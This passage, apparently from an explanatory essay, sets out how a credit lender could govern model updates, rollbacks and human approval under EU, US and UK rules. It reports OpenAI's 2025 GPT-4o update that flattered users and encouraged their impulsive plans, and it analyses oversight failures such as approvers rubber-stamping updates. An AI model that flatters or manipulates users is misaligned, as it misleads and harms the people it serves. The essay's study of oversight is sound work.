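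The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the bulletin that introduced the new guidance, also rescinded the agency's 1997 guidance on credit scoring, which had told managers to review how overrides performed. SR 26-2 doesn't discuss reviewers' overrides. Its closest passage recommends comparing results with expert judgment when a model's design relies heavily on that judgment. US banks still have other good reasons to track overrides.

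In November the OCC (2026) published a framework for examining banks' use of "Super Intelligence", the federal government's current term for AI. It mainly concerns generative and agentic systems. According to a footnote, the April guidance still applies to other models, which would include an ordinary credit score. The framework doesn't set supervisory expectations for banks, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026).

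### The UK's rule on gradual change

The UK's bank supervisor, the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), asks for more in its *Model risk management principles for banks* (2023), which took effect on 17 May 2024. The principles apply to banks with permission to use their own models to calculate how much capital they must hold, and cover all the models those banks use in business decisions, according to the overview page for the PRA's *SS1/23* (2023). The only change to these principles in the PRA's *Appendices to LIAF01/26* (2026) is to how long newly approved firms have to comply.

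Under the principles, a bank must write criteria for deciding whether a change is material and name the people or committee who approve it. The bank must test a material change by comparing the model's outputs before and after the change with actual outcomes. Staff independent of the model's developers and owners then review the change, in more depth if it is bigger.

The principles also cover models that update themselves. A bank must test for material changes that build up over time, so it can't avoid review by letting software change the model in small steps. According to the Prudential Regulation Authority's *PS6/23* (2023), the supervisor originally had a separate clause for such models but merged it with the one on model changes.

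Suppose the lender treats an update as material if it changes more than 2% of decisions. Each monthly refit changes 1%, so none counts as material. If the changes don't cancel out, after six months the model will decide 6% of applications differently, which affects 600 people a month. The lender would notice this only if it compared each candidate with the last reviewed model, not just with last month's.

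Banks must also analyse overrides as part of monitoring, but the principles describe this as evaluating adjustments to the model. They don't clearly cover a reviewer who changes one applicant's result. Under another clause, banks should consider whether repeated adjustments for the same weakness show that the model's design is flawed. By analogy, if the lender's reviewers keep correcting for second jobs, the lender should probably fix the model.

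### Three updates at the lender

The table applies these rules to three changes, assuming the lender is a bank covered by each regime. The EU column shows only whether each change needs a new conformity assessment.

| Update | EU AI Act | US guidance | UK principles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monthly refit with the same inputs | Not needed if the lender planned the refits | Validation depends on how often and how much the model changes | Testing and review if material, alone or together with earlier refits |
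| New data source | Likely if the lender didn't plan it and it affects compliance | Checks on the data's quality and relevance, and validation suited to the change | Probably material; closer scrutiny if the data are unconventional |
| Moved cut-off | Unclear; depends on whether the cut-off is part of the assessed system | Probably outside the definition of a model | Documented controls; wider rules considered only if the method is complex |

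In the earlier example, the seemingly routine monthly refit changed the output for 400 applicants, including 150 for whom the old model's output had been correct. The refit would pass every time under a plan that tested only overall accuracy.

Model developers are most likely to worry about adding a new data source. Suppose the lender adds mobile-phone payment records, and 800 of its 10,000 monthly applicants have none. If the software treats a missing record as a bad one and deducts 10 points, everyone in that group who would have scored 110 to 119 falls below the referral band. The band contains about 100 applicants per point, so if the 800 have typical scores, about 80 of them would be refused automatically instead of reviewed. The model could still become more accurate overall, because the records help with the other 9,200 applicants.

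The lender can move the cut-off by editing one line in a settings file, without changing the model's estimate of anyone's risk. Suppose it raises the pass mark from 120 points to 125 and moves the referral band with it, to between 115 and 135. About 500 people a month with 110 to 114 points now receive an automatic refusal instead of a 20-minute review. Another 500, with 131 to 135 points, wait for a reviewer when software would have approved them at once. Reviewers also judge everyone in between against a higher mark.

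Of the three updates, this one affects the most people, and the bank rules address it least. SR 26-2 excludes rule-based processes with no statistical or economic theory behind them. The British supervisor asks banks to consider applying its principles to such rules if they are both important and complex, but a single cut-off, though important, is simple. Afdideh and colleagues also leave rules applied to a model's output out of their survey of ways to change a trained model, though they accept that regulators may care about them.

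Technical measures of size can mislead in the same way. For general-purpose AI models, the test in the Commission's guidelines is whether a modification used more than a third of the original training's computing power. Afdideh and colleagues cite the objection that some techniques substantially alter a model's behaviour using almost no computing power. For the lender, a better measure is how many applicants would get a different decision, or lose a review, and who they are. The lender can calculate this before release by running last month's applications through both versions, including their cut-offs.

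### Whether an emergency rollback counts

A rollback changes which model decides people's applications, so it counts as a change even if the lender has used the restored version before. The AI Act's definition of substantial modification has no exception for rollbacks, and the same two conditions apply as for any other update. If the lender described the fallback in its initial assessment, the rollback was planned. If it didn't, restoring a version that met the requirements, along with the matching form and thresholds, would probably leave the system compliant, but restoring a version that the lender had replaced because it discriminated probably would not.

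The US guidance doesn't mention rollback, but in urgent cases it allows a bank to use a model before finishing validation. The bank must then pay closer attention to the model's limits, tell the people affected within the organisation, and add controls such as restricted use or closer monitoring. These conditions would suit a rollback fairly well, since the bank may have validated the old model on data that no longer resemble today's. In the UK, a bank's criteria for material changes would apply to a rollback too. The bank must already keep information about models it has retired, and this should include the weaknesses validators found.

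A rollback counts as a change, but the lender can approve the fallback version and the conditions for using it in advance, so that it doesn't have to wait for a committee. If a faulty model is wrong 8% of the time and the old one 5%, two weeks of waiting would add about 140 wrong decisions. The lender can restore the old version as soon as the conditions are met and have someone check within days whether its old faults have returned.

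## How can people approve updates without approving everything?

An approver who receives a new, nearly always harmless version of the lender's model every month may soon stop reading the approval requests. *Architecturally Significant MLOps Guidelines for ML Model Integration and Deployment* (2026), a review of practitioners' advice on running machine-learning systems, recommends both human approval before a model goes into use and small, frequent updates. An organisation that did both would send its approvers a steady stream of requests.

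The lender can reduce that stream by letting software handle changes that are small or easy to undo. *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (Nirujan, Paudel and Ginde, 2026) reviews 44 studies of how to build principles such as fairness and accountability into the software that trains and releases models. Several designs block a model if required evidence is missing, and one requires human approval only when the risk is high. Relatively few of the studies showed their designs working over a long period of real use.

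| Step | Who acts | Main support |
|---|---|---|
| Stop a faulty model or restore a tested one | Software, at once | Reasoned design; simulations of automatic rollback gave mixed results |
| Install a refit within limits set in advance | Software | A mathematical limit on the number of new errors |
| Install any other candidate | A person | Reasoned design |
| Judge a sample of the decisions that would change | Loan experts | Proofs and experiments, mostly outside lending |
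| Test the approvers | Staff outside the development team | Reasoned design, adapted from case review |
| Reopen decisions after a rollback | Reviewers | Reasoned design |

### What software may do alone

Ghanem proposes five criteria for deciding how much software may do on its own in computer security: the consequences of an action, whether someone can reverse it, how urgent it is, whether anyone can verify the result, and whether an attacker could exploit it. By these criteria, software should be able to restore a tested version of the lender's model without waiting for a person, because a fault may be harming more applicants every hour and staff can reverse the rollback the next day.

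Installing a model that refuses different people is rarely as urgent. The lender can remove the model later, but by then someone it wrongly refused may have lost the flat they needed the loan for. A person should therefore either decide whether to install that model or set the limits within which software may install it.

*Governed Self-Improvement for a Local-First Security Analyzer* (2026) divides authority in the same way for a security tool. Software trains and tests new versions in isolation, but a human must approve each one before it reaches users. Each cycle starts with the change that needs the fewest resources and is easiest to reverse, and goes further only if that isn't enough. The lender could similarly repair a faulty income field before retraining its model. During one of the project's tests, however, an automatic file migration replaced the model in use without any operator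 requesting or approving it. The lender's software should therefore check that the version making each decision is the approved one.

Stopping a model can also hurt people. Most loan applicants can wait a day, but if a welfare agency stops the model that approves food assistance, some claimants may go hungry. A hospital that switches off a tool like CHARTwatch loses its warnings about patients who are getting worse.

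The owner of each system therefore has to decide in advance what "stop" means. If a fault makes the lender's model too strict, software could hold the refusals and keep sending the approvals. The welfare agency could pay claims provisionally and check them later, and the hospital could keep the warnings on while telling staff that the warnings may be unreliable. A bank might not let software switch off its fraud checks, because a thief who learned what triggers a stop could cause one.

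After a rollback, software could also hold any refusals that the old model's known faults may have caused, for a reviewer to check. Checking 150 such refusals a month at 20 minutes each would take 50 hours. Software should never restore a version that the lender withdrew because it discriminated unlawfully.

### Limits for unattended refits

The lender can set limits once on how much a routine refit may change and let software install the refits that stay within them. The software has to be able to apply these limits before any repayment records arrive.

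Balachandran (2026), in *Pay Only for Disagreement*, starts from a fact that makes this possible. If the old and new models make the same decision about an applicant, the update can't have made that decision any more or less accurate. Therefore:

increase in the error rate ≤ share of decisions that change

If a refit changes 1% of a lender's 10,000 monthly decisions, it can add at most 100 errors a month, and only if every change is a mistake. The lender can count the changes by running last month's applications through the old and new models. In Balachandran's tests, which did not involve lending, 56% of the harmless updates passed this kind of check without anyone looking up correct answers.

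Those 100 changes could still fall on one group. If they all affected the 1,000 applicants under 25, a tenth of that group would get a different decision. The lender therefore needs a limit for each group as well, perhaps 2%, or 20 of the 1,000. If it set the group limit at 1%, a refit that changed 1% of decisions evenly would often exceed it by chance.

Because small changes add up, the overall limit should apply to the difference from the last version a person approved. If that limit is 2% and each monthly refit changes a different 1%, every third refit exceeds the limit and goes to a person, so the approver receives four requests a year instead of twelve.

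A refit can also stay within these limits and fail to improve the model. Sunaryono (2026), in *BRIDGE*, tested updates that had raised a model's score on validation data, the cases developers use to compare candidates. On separate data, 12.5% to 25.6% of these updates, depending on the collection of data sets, brought no improvement or made the model worse. The share was 38% to 64% among updates that had raised the score by half a point or less. Developers often use the same data to pick the best of many candidates and then to judge it, so its score is partly due to luck.

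Sunaryono's remedy is to test each choice on data that wasn't used to make it, and to accept an update only if even a cautious estimate of the gain exceeds half a point. This cut the share of false improvements to 1.7% or less. A test this strict will also reject some small but real improvements. The lender may not mind, because keeping a model that works saves it from having to check a new one.

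The lender could also state before training which applicants an update is meant to affect. In *Where Did the Update Go?*, Usama and Qadir (2026) tested this idea on language models, mainly with multiple-choice questions. When they trained a model on one subject or policy, only about 7% to 36% of the answers that changed fell within the intended area. In medical and legal updates to two models, accuracy outside that area moved by at most 1.3 percentage points, but 7% to 13% of the answers there switched between right and wrong. Someone who looked only at average accuracy would have missed almost all of these switches.

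A credit model that uses a few dozen inputs may behave differently, but the lender can run the same check without repayment records. Suppose an update should affect only the 1,000 applicants out of 10,000 who have second jobs. If it changes 500 decisions and 320 are in that group, the developers have to explain the other 180, which are 2% of the 9,000 applicants the update should not have affected.

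A candidate that exceeds a limit isn't necessarily bad. Sadeghian and colleagues warn against rolling back a model only because it disagrees with the old one, since after a sharp drift a good new model may disagree with an outdated one about nearly everything. *Candidate Comparability Before Promotion* (2026), a paper on network intrusion detection, even tried a rule that installed a retrained model only if it changed at least 15% of decisions. When a change is large, the lender should have a person check whether the new decisions are better.

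### The decisions that would change

A candidate like the one in the earlier example, which corrects 300 errors and makes 200 new ones, changes 500 of 10,000 decisions. This exceeds the limit, so the candidate goes to the approver. The lender checks the developers' estimate of the gain by replaying 10,000 past applications that were not in the candidate's training data.

If loan experts examined 100 of these applications at random, they would find about five changed decisions, of which about two would be worse. There is a 13% chance that they would find none that were worse. If they instead drew 100 from the 500 changed decisions, they would find about 40 that were worse. At 42 minutes per application, either sample takes 70 hours, but the second lets the lender estimate that the candidate makes 100 fewer errors per 10,000 applications, plus or minus 86. A random sample of all applications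 would need to include about 2,000 to be as precise.

Balachandran found a similar saving for harmless updates that changed too many decisions to pass without correct answers. The method needed a median of 327 correct answers, compared with 2,906 for random sampling. *Optimal Labelling Designs for Sequential Decisions on Language Model Updates* (2026) describes a way to stop even earlier. People label cases one at a time until the evidence shows that the update improved the model, worsened it or made a negligible difference. The lender could save expert time with such a rule, but stopping once the average effect is clear might leave too few labelled cases to show who would be worse off.

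The approver needs to see that as well, and the overall gain can hide it:

| | Changed decisions | Better | Worse | Net change in correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 applicants under 25 | 120 | 40 | 80 | −40 |
| 9,000 older applicants | 380 | 260 | 120 | +140 |
| All applicants | 500 | 300 | 200 | +100 |

A sample of 100 changed decisions would include only about 24 applicants under 25, so the experts should examine extra cases from small groups.

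*A Framework for Rapidly Developing and Deploying Protection Against Large Language Model Attacks* (2025) describes a team that already reviews such differences. Before a new version of the team's attack detector starts a shadow run, security specialists and the model's owners review where the new version's results differ from the current version's.

### Outcomes the replay can't supply

The lender won't know for certain which of the 500 changed decisions are better. Suppose the old model approved 280 of these applicants and the candidate model would refuse them. The lender has repayment records for this group if the loans are old enough. The old model refused the other 220, so the lender has no repayment records for them.

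Even if the records settled all 280 cases, with the new decision better in 170 and worse in 110, the total number of worse decisions could be anywhere from 110 to 330. The candidate's net effect could range from 280 fewer errors to 160 more. In practice the records can't settle every case, because a sound loan sometimes ends in default.

Loan experts can judge the missing cases, but they work from much the same file as the models and may share the models' mistakes. The random approvals described earlier would help a little. If the lender approves 360 refused applicants at random over a year, the candidate model would also have approved about 26 of them. Those 26 loans are enough to reveal a very high default rate but not a moderately high one.

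The lender can combine these sources. Year-old loans show who repaid, though under older economic conditions, and last month's applications show whom the candidate model would affect now. The approver should be able to see which results are based on repayment and which on an expert's opinion.

### How the approver decides

The approver's file should include the changed decisions, the results by group, the known weaknesses of both models, and a list of the people who would gain or lose a human review. It should also include the strongest argument for refusing the update, written by someone who didn't build it. Here, that argument would be that 80 applicants under 25 would receive wrong decisions that they don't receive now.

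An argument for refusing an update can also lead an approver to reject a good one, so the lender has to measure wrongful rejections of updates as well as wrongful approvals.

Next, the approver writes down a judgment before seeing whether the candidate passed the automated tests. Ghanem argues that someone who reads a machine's verdict first no longer provides an independent check. In the heart-sound experiment, the first answers stayed accurate, but judging first didn't protect the final ones. The lender should therefore keep the first judgment and require a written reason for any change. If approvers often switch from "refuse" to "approve" after seeing that the tests passed, they are probably deferring to the tests.

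The approver in this example can't decide on technical grounds alone. Refusing the candidate would mean about 100 more errors a month overall until the developers produce a better one, but a net 40 fewer for applicants under 25. The lender should state in advance how much harm to one group it will accept for a gain to others, and the approver needs the authority to apply that policy even if it delays a profitable release.

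If the approver doesn't answer by the deadline, the current model stays in use. This protects applicants from an update nobody has considered, but it also leaves them subject to the current model even if it is failing. An unanswered request should therefore pass to a named deputy.

### OpenAI's flattering update

People can approve an update even when they have seen warning signs and have the time and authority to stop it. In April 2025, OpenAI released a version of GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, that flattered users and encouraged their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how this happened.

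The update combined several changes, including a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial by itself. OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main signal that had limited sycophancy, the tendency to please the user too much.

Before release, OpenAI's standard tests generally looked good, and a small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. None of the tests required for release measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI considered holding the update back because of this but decided to release it.

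OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, it could see that something was wrong. That night it changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the harm, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, so a fault lasting a few days could reach many of them.

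Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Fortune (2025) that the behaviour clearly went against the company's published approach. OpenAI had stated that its models shouldn't be sycophantic but hadn't made this a condition of release. It later promised to block releases over problems such as deception or personality, even if its metrics looked good and testers' impressions were the only evidence. It also planned to let volunteers try some updates first.

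The lender could adopt a similar rule and hold any candidate update that draws a documented objection until someone has investigated the objection. But one case can't show that testers' unease is a reliable warning, and OpenAI doesn't report how often testers felt uneasy about updates that turned out to be fine. If they felt uneasy before every release, blocking each one would have stopped useful updates too.

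A lender would also have more trouble noticing its mistake. ChatGPT's users could see the flattery in their own conversations and show them to each other, whereas a refused borrower sees one refusal. By watching what happened after release, OpenAI had an answer in three days, but the lender might have to wait a year. However, the lender can eventually compare its decisions with repayments, while people may disagree about when a supportive chatbot becomes a flattering one.

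The favourable user ratings are a closer parallel, because users can prefer a model that is worse for them, just as a lender's profit can rise while its model wrongly refuses more young applicants. An approver who sees only the measure the developers tried to improve is likely to miss this kind of harm.

### Testing the approvers

The lender can test its approvers with deliberately defective candidate updates, much as it tests case reviewers with seeded errors. *VeriPhy* (2026), which concerns AI systems that model the physical world, plans to measure how many deliberately bad updates human reviewers catch but does not yet report a catch rate. It lists reviewer fatigue and rubber-stamping as risks and proposes showing people only the borderline updates.

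At the lender, nobody would then review a bad update that comfortably passed the automated tests. Staff should therefore also examine a few of the automatically installed refits.

The test candidates should have realistic faults. One might read annual income as monthly, another might concentrate its errors on students, and a third might score well only because it was tested on its own training data. Staff must also make sure the release software can't install a test candidate, even if the approver accepts it.

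Luo and Gao evaluate their human and automated judges by net detection rate, which would suit this test. It is the share of real problems that a judge reports minus the share of sound cases that the judge wrongly reports as problems. An approver who refuses eight of ten defective candidates and three of ten sound ones has a rate of 0.8 − 0.3, or 0.5. Someone who approves everything or refuses everything scores zero.

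Ten defective candidates are too few to measure an approver's catch rate precisely. Someone who catches eight could have a true rate anywhere from about 44% to 97%. The test can still identify someone who catches almost nothing, and it gives approvers practice they won't get from four real requests a year.

A second check helps most if it fails on different candidates from the first. Suppose the automated tests miss 20% of defective candidates and the approver misses 30%. If their mistakes are unrelated, only 6% of the defective candidates get past both. If the approver also misses everything that the tests miss, 20% get through. Ghanem's formula expresses this as:

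share that escapes both = automated miss rate × approver's miss rate + covariance

The *covariance* measures how far the two checks tend to miss the same candidates. In the second case it is 14 percentage points.

Hiring an outside challenger doesn't guarantee independence. Ghanem points out that models from different companies may have learned from the same data. A challenger who relied on the same credit bureau as the lender would probably have missed the Equifax fault, while one who compared the scores with customers' bank statements might have found it.

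The lender should record every refusal, the reasons for it and what happened next. A long run of approvals is suspicious but doesn't prove that the approver isn't reading the requests. If requests included false improvements as often as Sunaryono found with the simple rule of accepting any higher score, the chance of 12 in a row without one would be between 3% and 20%. It would be higher if the lender used a stricter automated test.

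The lender can learn more easily from refused models than from refused borrowers. It can keep running a refused model in shadow, without using its outputs to make decisions, and compare those outputs with repayments a year later. The comparison still lacks outcomes for people who didn't receive loans, but it can show whether an approver has been rejecting better models.

### What the lender owes people after a rollback

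In the earlier rollback example, the faulty model had already made about 210 extra errors in 7,000 decisions, so the lender rescores those applications with the restored model. Suppose the two models disagree about 450 people. The restored model is right about 330 of them and the faulty one about the other 120, which accounts for the 210 extra errors. Automatically reversing all 450 decisions would correct 330 errors but create 120 new ones, so reviewers have to decide these cases again.

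They should start with the people who were refused. If 290 of the 450 were refused, reviewing each case for 20 minutes would take almost 100 hours. The other 160 received loans that the restored model would have refused. The lender shouldn't demand the money back from people who did nothing wrong, but it can offer early help to any who start to struggle with repayments.

Rescoring doesn't reveal mistakes that both models made. If the faulty model was wrong about 560 people, the restored model would correct 330 of those decisions but repeat the other 230 mistakes. The lender can reach some of those 230 people by writing to everyone it refused during the period. If that is 2,100 people and a tenth ask for a review, the extra reviews would take 70 hours.

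The letter should say that a faulty model contributed to the decision, what the lender has done about it and how to ask for a human review. If a reviewer has already reversed the refusal, the letter should say so and make a new offer. By then, some applicants may have borrowed elsewhere at a higher rate, and a late approval won't cover the extra interest. The lender needs a compensation policy before this happens, because the staff dealing with the fault will have a strong incentive to keep payments low.

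The lender must also mark the faulty decisions in its records, so that the next model doesn't learn from them.

### Delay, expertise and routine

Human approval takes time, and some evidence supports critics of slow releases. In Sadeghian and colleagues' tests, removing the trial stage improved results on most data streams when retraining required few resources. But that trial was automated and took much longer than a prompt human decision would. With the default settings, the framework needs about 6,390 cases to adapt fully after drift begins. The canary stages take 3,700 of those cases, or 11 days at the lender's volume. An approver who took two more days would delay the new model for about 667 applications. If the new model were one percentage point more accurate, the delay would cause about seven extra errors.

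Software can make the most urgent repairs without approval, by stopping the model or restoring an old one. This isn't enough if the economy changes so sharply that every stored version is out of date. Sadeghian and colleagues describe an emergency override for a similar situation. After a candidate has failed, retraining can resume early if accuracy has fallen severely, enough outcomes are available, the data look clean and a minimum time has passed. The next candidate still goes through the canary.

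The lender couldn't apply the accuracy condition directly, because it learns outcomes a year late. It could use early missed payments and a quick expert review of recent cases instead. One senior person could then approve a release to a small share of applicants within hours, and the full review could follow within a week. If nobody is available, the software should hold refusals for reviewers until someone is available.

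Another objection is that an executive or a lending manager doesn't know enough about machine learning to approve a model. Ghanem leaves three jobs to people: deciding what the system should do, answering for the result, and stopping the system as a last resort. None of these requires reading the code. But a lending manager probably couldn't tell if the developers had tested a model on its own training data.

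The lender can divide the work so that nobody has to know everything. A statistician from outside the development team checks that the replay was sound, loan experts judge the changed decisions, and the approver weighs the results for different groups. This fails if they all rely on the developers' summary. Each should see the underlying evidence and be able to hold the release.

The most serious objection is that this approach only moves routine approval up a level, and it could. Nirujan and colleagues report that staff who receive many unhelpful alerts may start to ignore them or switch off the monitoring. An approver could react the same way to limits so tight that every refit needs a signature.

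The approver gets only four requests a year, and so has more time to read the evidence than a reviewer with 4.2 minutes for each file. The lender can test whether the approver uses that evidence. If the net detection rate stays near zero despite a better file and more practice, the lender shouldn't count that approval as a safeguard. A lender with the staff to check only two large updates a year can also limit itself to two, and keep a tested model in use between them.
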